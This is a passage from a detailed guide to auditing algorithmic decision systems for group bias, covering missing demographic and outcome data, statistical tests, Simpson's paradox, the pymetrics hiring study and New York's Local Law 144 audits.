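Small samples can even reverse a result. When the parole model's true gap was 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people suggested that the model disadvantaged white people, as did 25% of samples of 500.

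The missing values were all in the model's five most important inputs. They made a fair model look biased and a very biased one look slightly better. This is concerning because real records often have more gaps for disadvantaged groups, and few auditors would worry about a file that was 99% complete.

Removing whole inputs also made estimates unreliable. In the researchers' judgement, this happened after the parole data lost five to seven of its weaker inputs, or after the insurance data lost two or three. When the racial gap was large, the auditor tended to underestimate it. These errors occur only if the auditor has to run the model on the reduced records. If the file already contains the system's original predictions, removing inputs doesn't change the comparison between groups, so an auditor should always ask for those predictions.

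The worst substitute was synthetic data, which is made by software that learns the patterns in real records and generates invented people who resemble them. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs. One made every model look fair, however biased it was, and the other three hid part of the gap. They conclude that synthetic data shouldn't replace real data in a fairness audit, which is a warning for the New York auditors who rely on artificial test data.

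Training a copy of the model worked about as well as having its predictions, provided the data was complete and sufficient. In the parole case, the auditor needed about 160% more records because most of the records went into training the copy. A real auditor would also have to know the right model type and settings, which an uncooperative company is unlikely to supply.

The share of estimates within the range is a strict measure, since an estimate slightly outside it can still support the right conclusion. But the simulations made the auditor's task easier by including only two racial groups and by giving the auditor everyone's race and eventual outcome, when auditors of real systems often have neither.

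### Finding out who belongs to which group

Tomar (2025) points out in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data. Some institutions never asked for it, and some people decline to give it.

The law can also make it harder for auditors to get the data they need. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting data on traits such as race and sex, so that they couldn't use it to discriminate, according to Dong and Wang (2026) in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. Lenders typically leave race and sex out of their models for similar reasons, but such models can still favour some groups, as Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) note in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*. To check for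 this, the auditor needs the data that the lender has avoided.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Disability usually counts as health data, while age and sex are not covered by this restriction. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible exception in the AI Act for data strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but says it is legally uncertain how the exception fits with the GDPR.

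**Asking people** gives the best information about those who answer, but they may be few and unrepresentative. LinkedIn asks its US members for their race in a voluntary survey, and about 6% have answered, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). When the company's researchers tried to correct for who had chosen to answer, they got the direction of a bias right but couldn't reliably measure its size. An employer could probably get more answers by asking every applicant, explaining why, and keeping the answers where recruiters can't see them. Asking is often the only way to learn about disability, since nobody can estimate it from a name and address, though some people will understandably keep it to themselves.

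**Linking records.** A trusted body that already holds personal data, such as migration background, can match it to the system's decisions. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple score to help choose which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. The score was based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Investigators at first had to rely on surnames to judge who was affected, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The national statistics office then supplied totals by migration background, which showed that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others, even when their risk of fraud was low. The Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

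The auditors never needed to know any individual student's background, which is an advantage. But private companies can't request these figures from the Dutch statistics office, and matching can fail for people who have moved or changed their names. Any file that links names to ethnicity would also be dangerous if it leaked.

Auditors in the United States often estimate a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. Using census figures, they might calculate, for example, a 70% chance that someone with a given surname and address is Hispanic. In 2013 the federal consumer finance regulator used this method to detect racial disparities in car loans.

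Its accuracy varies a lot by race and sex. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of more than 38 million voters in six southern states. It was right for 90.6% of white women, 64.8% of Asian men and 55.2% of Asian women. One cause is that many women take their husband's surname. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, the method correctly identified 10.9% from their current surname and 50.6% from their earlier one. This is a serious weakness in an audit that compares groups defined by both race and sex.

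Errors in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. If 20% of people in each of two equally large groups are assigned to the other group, approval rates of 70% and 50% will look like 66% and 54%. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that the surname method understated racial gaps in small-business loan approvals by about two fifths. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) puts the gap at 1.4 percentage points with that method and 2.3 with estimates based on photographs, which can also be wrong. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, used a statistical correction that reduced the error by up to 84% in one test. But Dasanaike found that the same correction nearly doubled the apparent difference in party preference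 between Asian men and women, partly because some women change their surnames when they marry.

Guessing people's gender or race can also harm them. Dong and Wang argue that estimating gender from names can help measure discrimination against women, but misclassifies some transgender and nonbinary people and can't measure discrimination against them. They would allow it only for group-level findings that auditors can't reasonably get another way. Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn limits the privacy risk. One team holds the race estimates and another holds the system's scores. The teams combine the two in encrypted form, decrypt only the group results and delete the individual estimates. Because both teams work for LinkedIn, an outside auditor would still want to inspect the process.

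An auditor with no demographic data can still search for groups that the system treats unusually. Holstege and colleagues used software that repeatedly split the Dutch students into clusters with different rates of high-risk scores. The worst-affected cluster had many vocational students who lived near their parents, and it matched the groups that official figures showed were disadvantaged. This was partly to be expected, since DUO's rules gave those students higher scores. The method can find such clusters, but someone who knows the students still has to work out who is in them and whether the difference is justified.

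### When nobody learns the outcome

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. The auditor wants to know what share of all the reliable applicants the system turned away, but nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. The share is zero if none would have and 43% (400 out of 940) if all would have, and the auditor can't narrow that range from the lender's own records.

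The best way to find out how many rejected applicants would have repaid is to approve a few of them at random. If the lender gives small loans to 40 of the 400 rejected applicants and 28 repay, then about 280 of the 400 would probably have repaid, and the system turned away about 34% of reliable applicants. With only 40 loans, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 29% to 38%, and comparing men with women would take many more loans. At $1,000 a loan, the 12 defaults would cost the lender at most $12,000. They could also leave 12 people with debts they can't pay, so the lender should keep the loans small and avoid harsh debt collection.

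Other remedies use existing information. If the lender relaxed its cut-off for a few months, the auditor can see how the extra borrowers did, but not how people with much lower scores would have done. A credit bureau may have records of whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But applicants who found another loan were probably better risks than those who didn't, and the terms may have been different. If none of these remedies is possible, the auditor should report the whole range from 0% to 43% rather than assume that every rejection was correct.

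Random approvals aren't acceptable everywhere. A parole board can't release people at random to check its model. A hospital has a different problem. It sees what happens to every patient, but its treatment changes the result. If nurses respond to a sepsis alert and prevent the illness, a correct alert may look like a false alarm.

Sometimes the organisation knows the outcomes but won't share them. Lighthouse Reports, a news organisation, was refused this data on privacy grounds when it investigated a European welfare-fraud system. It could still compare how often the system flagged different groups, but not how often the flags were wrong.

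### How an organisation can shape the evidence

An organisation can influence an audit by choosing which records to provide, without altering any of them. Suppose a résumé scorer recommends 400 of every 1,000 men all year. It recommends 260 of every 1,000 women until an update in July, and 360 afterwards. With equal numbers of applicants before and after the update, the impact ratio for the year is 0.78. An auditor who receives only the records from after the update will calculate 0.90. The employer may have sent only those for an honest reason, since they describe the current version. But the report would then omit the women who applied before the update, so the auditor should ask for the whole year's records and give both figures.

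Whose records the auditors receive matters just as much. An employer might leave out incomplete applications, or a vendor might supply records only from its most careful customers. Zaccour and colleagues also cite research showing that an organisation could deliberately select a sample that makes a biased system look fair.

The auditor may not notice, because companies often omit or only partly disclose how they sampled the data, where it came from and which version of the model produced it, as practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues. Companies that offer controlled access also tend to make auditors state their purpose in advance, which gives them time to prepare.

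The auditor should therefore choose the period, draw the sample and check the totals against a record the organisation produced for another purpose. If the employer sent 8,200 rejection letters but the file contains 7,500 rejections, the auditor should ask the employer to explain the missing 700.

Outside auditors can avoid this dependence by collecting their own data, but they take a legal risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers. Some US auditors also worry that they could be prosecuted under the federal computer crime law for breaking a website's terms of service.

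### Privacy and trade secrets

Organisations have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Applicants didn't agree to have strangers read their files, a vendor may have spent years on its model, and a fraud system becomes easier to evade once its rules leak. Secrecy can also protect an organisation from embarrassment. The Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare-fraud system. The UK government dropped a biased visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it.

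It helps to decide separately what the auditor may see and what the auditor may publish. Zaccour and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act deals with privacy at publication and doesn't restrict what the auditor can examine. The GDPR also leaves room for auditors to see the data they need. It limits personal data to what is necessary, but it also requires the data to be "adequate" for its purpose, and data too limited to support the audit would not meet that requirement.

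Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They were writing about developers of the most advanced AI, but any vendor could allow this. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. The agreement should cover code and personal records but leave the auditor free to publish results for each group, such as how many women the product rejected. Trade secrets may justify keeping code private, but they are a poor reason to hide those results.

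For personal records, the organisation can replace names with random codes and have the auditor work on the organisation's computers and take away only totals. Small groups are the hardest case, because their members are the easiest to identify and often the most likely to be harmed. The auditor should see the exact figures for these groups, and can then add random noise or combine several years of data before publishing.

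### The minimum to request

An auditor of a decision system in use should ask for at least the following:

- One row for every person the system assessed during the whole audit period, including incomplete, withdrawn and overridden cases, with a code in place of the name.
- The information the system received about each person, with blanks left blank.
- The system's original output for each person, with the date, the model version and the cut-off then in force.
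- The final decision, and whether a member of staff overrode the system.
- The eventual outcome where the organisation knows it, and how it found out.
- Any demographic data, how the organisation obtained it, and how much is missing for each group.
- An explanation of every column. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that working out what tables and columns mean takes up 90% of the work.
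- A note of who extracted the data, how they did it, and what they left out.
- A log of all changes to the model, settings and cut-offs.
- Complaints, appeals, monitoring alerts and earlier audits.
- The vendor's documentation, the impact assessment and the instructions given to staff.
- A test copy of the system, and interviews with people who use it every day.

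## Testing outcomes across groups

An auditor who has data with one row for each person the system assessed can run an outcome test, which compares how often people in each group get a favourable result and how often the system is wrong about them. The arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet, but deciding what to count is harder, and the same records can produce a reassuring or an alarming figure depending on that choice.

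### Choosing the decision and the groups

A hiring process includes several decisions, and it's best to test each one separately. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and a recruiter then interviews 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The impact ratio is 1 for the tool's recommendations but 0.7 for interviews. An auditor who tested only the tool would miss the gap, and one who tested only the interviews might blame the tool for it.

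The auditor also has to decide which result counts as favourable. Suppose a benefits agency flags 10% of one group's claims for investigation and 5% of another's. If the auditor counts not being flagged as favourable, the rates are 90% and 95%, and the impact ratio is 0.95, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the first group are twice as likely to face an investigation. The rule works poorly when the harmful result is rare, so the auditor should report the flag rates as well.

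Auditors usually compare outcomes by sex, race and the two combined, and by age and disability where the data exist. Combinations matter because a tool can disadvantage Black women even when its averages for women and for Black applicants both look acceptable. But each extra comparison increases the chance of a false alarm.

The auditor should write down all these choices before seeing any results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of published Local Law 144 audits, mentions the risk of what other researchers call "discrimination-hacking", which means picking the data or the model that gives the most flattering figures.

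### Checking whether a gap could be chance

Take the earlier example of a tool that recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8. The gap of ten people might be luck. The standard check is a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the gaps that chance would produce if the tool treated both groups alike:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the number of people in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in 20.

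In this example, p is 0.45 and the denominator is 0.070, so z is 0.10/0.070, or about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six, which is too often to rule out chance as the explanation. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the denominator falls to 0.022 and z rises to 4.5, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in 100,000.

The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases because it doesn't measure how much evidence there is. At these rates, the gap becomes significant with about 190 people in each group. An employer with smaller groups can't conclude that its tool is fair just because the gap isn't significant. If the tool hasn't changed, the auditor can add another year of data. The formula is unreliable for groups of only a few people, so a statistician would use an exact test.

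Very large samples create the opposite problem. If a tool recommends 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is 2.8, but the impact ratio is 0.96. The gap is almost certainly real but fairly small, so auditors commonly look for both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96.

The EEOC has sent the White House a plan to review that would drop the guidelines behind the 0.8 threshold, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An auditor can avoid depending on any threshold by publishing the selection rates, the number of people in each group and the value of z.

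### Comparing error rates

Two groups can have the same selection rate while one suffers most of the mistakes. Suppose a hospital system monitors 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It raises an alert for 100 of each, so the selection rates are equal. During the audit period, 60 men and 60 women deteriorate. The system raises an alert for 48 of those men but only 30 of those women, so it misses 20% of the men who needed help and 50% of the women.

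An auditor should look at two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. The miss rate is the share of the people who deteriorated that the system failed to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else that it flagged.

The same z formula works for error rates, but the groups are smaller. For the hospital's miss rates, n is the 60 patients of each sex who deteriorated, even though the system assessed 1,000. The gap between the two miss rates is still large enough to give a z of 3.4. Miss rates of 20% and 30% would give a z of only about 1.3, so a hospital might need several years of records to detect a difference of that size.

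### When fairness measures conflict

A system can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. The table shows a hypothetical fraud-detection system that assesses 1,000 claims from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 200 | 100 |
| Claims the system flags | 320 | 160 |
| Flags that are correct | 160 (50%) | 80 (50%) |
| Share of improper claims that the system catches | 80% | 80% |
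| Proper claims that the system wrongly flags | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (9%) |

The agency can correctly say that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups and that the system catches the same share of improper claims in each. But an honest claimant in group A is still more than twice as likely as one in group B to face a needless investigation. ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS had a similar disagreement about that tool.

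Better software usually can't remove the conflict, because the numbers are tied together:

false-alarm rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − c) / c] × d

In this formula, b is the share of the group's claims that are improper, c is the share of flags that are correct, and d is the share of improper claims that the system catches. If c and d are the same for both groups but b differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too, unless the system never raises a false alarm. The agency could reduce false alarms in group A by raising that group's cut-off score, but it would then catch fewer of the group's improper claims. It would also treat people differently because of their group, which may be illegal.

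The auditor should report all of these rates and explain how each kind of error affects people. For a fraud system that stops payments during an investigation, the false-alarm rate deserves the most attention. The auditor should also ask where the figure for improper claims came from. If investigators have always looked harder at group A, that extra scrutiny may account for part of the difference between 200 and 100.

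### How pooling can hide a gap

Adding together the results for different jobs can make a gap disappear. Suppose an employer uses the same tool to fill two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Job 2 | 90 of 300 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 180 of 400 (45%) | 228 of 400 (57%) | 1 (the most-selected group) |

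Black applicants do worse than White applicants in both jobs, and both gaps are statistically significant, but they do better when the two jobs are pooled. An auditor who saw only the pooled figures in the bottom row would calculate an impact ratio of 0.79 for White applicants and might report adverse impact on the wrong group.

This happens because most Black applicants applied for job 1, where the tool recommends three quarters of applicants, and most White applicants applied for job 2, where it recommends about a quarter, so the pooled rates mostly reflect which job people applied for. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

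When samples are small, it is better to calculate the gap within each job and average the gaps than to pool the jobs, although pooling produces bigger samples and Local Law 144 allows it. Here the gaps are 20 and 12 percentage points and the jobs have equal numbers of applicants, so the average gap is 16 points to the disadvantage of Black applicants. Jobs with more applicants should count for more in the average, and the report should still list any job with an unusually large gap.

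### Pooled results at pymetrics

The best evidence that pooling hides real gaps comes from pymetrics, the company whose software checks were audited by Northeastern University researchers in 2021. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but it couldn't veto their findings.

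Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics did when it published results. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants.

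Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published pooled results that also showed no cause for concern.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

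| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants made up a tenth of all positions but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications, because they drew many applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the figure as 26% of Black applicants, but 26% is the share of applications. If the models had recommended everyone in the affected positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and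 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

Even averaging the positions within each broad type of occupation hid most of this, leaving only architecture and engineering with ratios below 0.8. The gaps were mainly racial. Only 17 positions had adverse impact on women as a whole, but 44% of applications from Black women went to positions that had adverse impact on Black women.

### Correcting for many tests

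Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms. If an auditor compared men and women at 1,000 fair positions, about 50 would have a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to allow for this.

For each position, the auditor calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, then lists the positions from lowest probability to highest. With ten positions, the limit is 0.005 for the first, 0.010 for the second, and so on up to 0.050 for the last. The auditor finds the position furthest down the list whose probability is within its limit, and counts that position and all those above it as significant.

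Suppose the five lowest probabilities are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and the other five are above 0.05. Five positions would count as significant without the correction, but only the three lowest do with it, because 0.030 and 0.040 are above their limits of 0.020 and 0.025. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions that count as significant after the correction will be false alarms.

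For Black applicants at pymetrics, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82. At most about four of the 82 are likely to be false alarms, so chance can't explain the overall pattern. The researchers point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can investigate a single employer. An employer that tests one position for one group makes only one comparison, so it doesn't need the correction.

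### Limits of the pymetrics figures

About 60% of the applicants hadn't given their race. The researchers left them out, along with any position where fewer than 30 applicants had given theirs. They expect the true amount of adverse impact to be greater than they found. That is very likely for the number of people affected, since they couldn't count most of the applicants. But the 10.6% figure could be too high or too low, because people who give their race may do better or worse in the games than people who don't.

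Only 16% of the applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country. The four-fifths rule is still a useful measure for people in London or Delhi, but a low ratio there is not evidence that an employer broke US law. Employers also used the scores in different ways, and some sorted applicants into three or five bands.

The data are at least four years old, and another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022. The results don't describe its current product, or how well newer tools that read résumés with language models treat different groups. The lesson about pooling applies to any hiring tool, so an employer buying one today should ask the vendor for results for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and be wary if the vendor can supply only an overall figure.

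### People whom every model rejects

An audit of a single employer can't detect whether the same people are being turned away everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because they could follow each person across applications.

Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. If four unrelated decisions each had that rejection rate, all four would reject the same person about 3% of the time (0.42⁴). The researchers also made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and again found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Even among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

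Part of the reason is that the decisions weren't separate. Some 42 of the models served more than one company, so an applicant could get the same score from two employers without knowing it. The company also reused a person's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly while ill could be judged on those results for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ, and a weak applicant may deserve several rejections. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they couldn't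 separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants.

In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. This is only somewhat reassuring, because nobody applies for 495 jobs. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar people had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected for every job to below one in 1,000. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Only the vendor, or a regulator with the vendor's records, could run this test regularly.

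### What 116 New York audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues examined how outcome tests work in practice under New York City's Local Law 144. They looked for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no public collection kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions.

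The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Some employers had posted their new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they could verify its data. They probably missed other reports, and employers that hide their audits may well have worse results.

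Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. The researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the rest. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group roughly the same result however biased the tool is, so these audits did not test the tool. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

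The researchers also found identical results in reports from different employers. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, for example, seemed to share some underlying analyses. This may be legal, since the employers can rely on pooled data. But a job applicant who reads one of these reports usually can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer.

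In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. In one case, the auditor had ignored groups below 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group, but still reported a ratio for a small group with a higher rate than the comparison group. A reader who compared such a ratio with one from another report would be comparing numbers calculated in different ways.

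For tools that give scores, the law's method can also miss a gap. Suppose a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group scores above the median of 60 points. The law's impact ratio is then 1. But the employer interviews only people who score above 80, and 40 men and 20 women do, so the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores, which would reveal this gap and show what would happen if the employer moved the cut-off.

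The audits were meant to be yearly, but the researchers found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or put the new report somewhere hard to find. Some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit, so they would not have detected any change since then.

One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently omitted both the number of applicants in each group and the number with missing data.

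### Putting bounds on missing data

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, this information was missing for more than half of the applicants. Auditors usually leave these people out, which is safe only if they resemble everyone else.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. For any group, they assumed that everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to it, and considered the cases where the tool had recommended none or all of them:

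r / (k + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (r + x) / (k + x)

Here k is the number of people known to belong to the group, r is the number of them that the tool recommended, and x is the number of people with missing information. Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool recommended 40 of 100 women and 50% of men, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. The reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, but auditors can't tell from it whether the tool favours men or women. If the 50 were all women and the tool recommended none of them, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool recommended all of them, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.2.

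The formula keeps the men's rate at 50%, although some of the missing people may be men. If there were 100 men of known sex and the men's rate could also change, the range would be slightly wider, from about 0.52 to 1.30. But it's unlikely that all 50 of the missing people are women. If half are, as among the applicants who answered, the formula gives a range of 0.64 to 1.04.

Across the New York audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that people with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. A lower bound below 0.8 means that a tool's result might have broken the four-fifths rule, so neither percentage shows how many results actually did.

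An auditor can learn more by looking at what happened to the people with missing information, as Gerchick and colleagues also recommend. The tool's output for them is usually on file. If it recommended about 45% of the 50 applicants, they look much like everyone else. If it recommended only 10%, the auditor should find out why. The applicants may have abandoned the application, or been wary of giving personal details to an employer they expected to discriminate.

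### What outcome tests leave open

A tool that recommended applicants by coin toss would be useless, but it would pass almost every test in this section because its selection and error rates would be similar for every group. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the lasting question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Auditors can't tell that from equal selection rates. They also can't tell whether a system has the wrong target, like the health system that predicted cost instead of need.

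Like the lender that approved a few rejected applicants at random, an employer can test whether its tool helps. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the pymetrics researchers, Sarah Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. Suppose an employer interviews 100 applicants whom the tool recommended and 100 chosen at random from those it rejected, without telling the interviewers which are which. If 33 of the recommended applicants and 30 of the others do well, the tool adds very little. If the numbers are 50 and 20, the tool is selecting for something interviewers value, which may not be the same as doing the job well. Bana suggests repeating the test regularly, because the work probably changes faster than the algorithm.

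Outcome tests also can't show what causes a gap. Bana guesses that behaviour in the pymetrics games was a proxy for race. One game measured how players handled risk by having them pop balloons, and Bana notes that risk can look very different to someone living in poverty. The models also learned from each employer's current staff, who may not have been very diverse. The researchers have no causal evidence for either explanation, and the remedies would differ. An employer might drop a game if the first is right, or choose different employees as examples if the second is. An auditor with a test copy could try both changes and measure the gap again. This would also help show whether a less discriminatory tool could do the same job, which Bommasani and colleagues couldn't determine from their data.

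Some faults affect every group equally, so comparing groups does not reveal them. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026), an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. It also found that generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. An auditor can check for inconsistency by submitting 50 CVs twice each and counting how many cross the cut-off. If six do, about one applicant in eight gets a result that could change on a second try, whatever the impact ratio.

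## Reviewing individual decisions and the staff who act on them

An auditor can compare outcomes across groups without reading the case files, but somebody has to read them to find out whether particular decisions were right. Suppose a system recommends whether to approve each claim for disability benefit, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The agency might deny men and women at the same rate and still decide many of their claims wrongly.

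### What an auditor can learn from case files

- **Wrong facts.** The system may have merged the records of two people with the same name and date of birth, so that one claimant seems to have the other's wages.
- **Missing context.** A claimant's score drops because she missed two medical appointments. A letter in the file explains that she was in hospital on both days, but the system doesn't use letters.
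- **Unlawful reasons.** A caseworker's note might say that a woman doesn't need the benefit because she has a husband. In the statistics, she is just one more denial.
- **Harm to people too few to count.** The agency interviews claimants by telephone, and the system marks down anyone who doesn't answer. Three of the year's 10,000 claimants are deaf, and all three lose their claims. A statistical test can't establish much from three people, but one of their files would be enough to expose the problem.

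A file contains only what somebody wrote down, so the auditor may need to ask the claimant what happened. The auditor also needs a random sample of files, because a memorable file can make a rare fault look common.

### Drawing the sample

If reviewers read 300 files drawn at random from the full log and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%. If exactly 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year could therefore still be getting up to about 1,000 of them wrong. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives approximately the same limit, so 100 files with no errors would rule out only error rates above about 3%.

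If the reviewers find six errors in the 300 files, the best estimate is 2%, and the 95% range is roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

A random sample will include few people from small groups. If a group makes up 2% of claimants, about six of the 300 files will be theirs, and finding no errors in those six is compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. The auditor should therefore add cases in which mistakes are especially likely or harmful. A hundred extra files might be 40 denials, 40 cases in which the caseworker overrode the system, and 20 complaints.

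The auditor should keep the two sets of files separate when calculating the error rate. If reviewers find six errors in the 300 random files and 30 in the 100 extra ones, combining them gives 36 errors in 400 files, or 9%. The best estimate for the agency's decisions as a whole is still 2%, the rate in the random files.

### Reading the files blind

Reviewers who can see the system's answer may simply agree with it. A sound procedure hides that answer at first:

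1. Someone outside the review team prepares each file as it stood on the day of the decision, and removes the system's output, the caseworker's decision and anything that happened later.
2. Two reviewers who know the benefit rules read the file separately. Each decides whether to approve the claim and writes down the facts and the rule behind that decision.
3. The reviewers then see what the system recommended and what the caseworker did. They note any errors and say whether they have changed their minds, but they don't alter their first answers.
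4. If the two reviewers disagree, they discuss the case. If they still disagree, a third reviewer gives a view.
5. The auditor keeps the original answers, the final judgement and the reasons for both.

Reviewers should not see later events, because hindsight affects judgement. A reviewer who knows that a claimant went back to work a month later may think the denial was wise, although the caseworker could not have known that. The blinding won't be perfect, since a caseworker's notes may mention the score. Whoever prepares the files should remove such remarks and keep a list of them for step 3.

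If two reviewers each read 300 files at 20 minutes a file, they need 200 hours in total, or five weeks of one person's time. To save time, the second reviewer could read only 100 of the files. This would still show how well the reviewers agree, but nobody would catch the first reviewer's mistakes in the other 200.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers can agree on most cases and still disagree about most of the difficult ones. Suppose they judge 100 claims:

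| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B denies |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 85 | 5 |
| Reviewer A denies | 5 | 5 |

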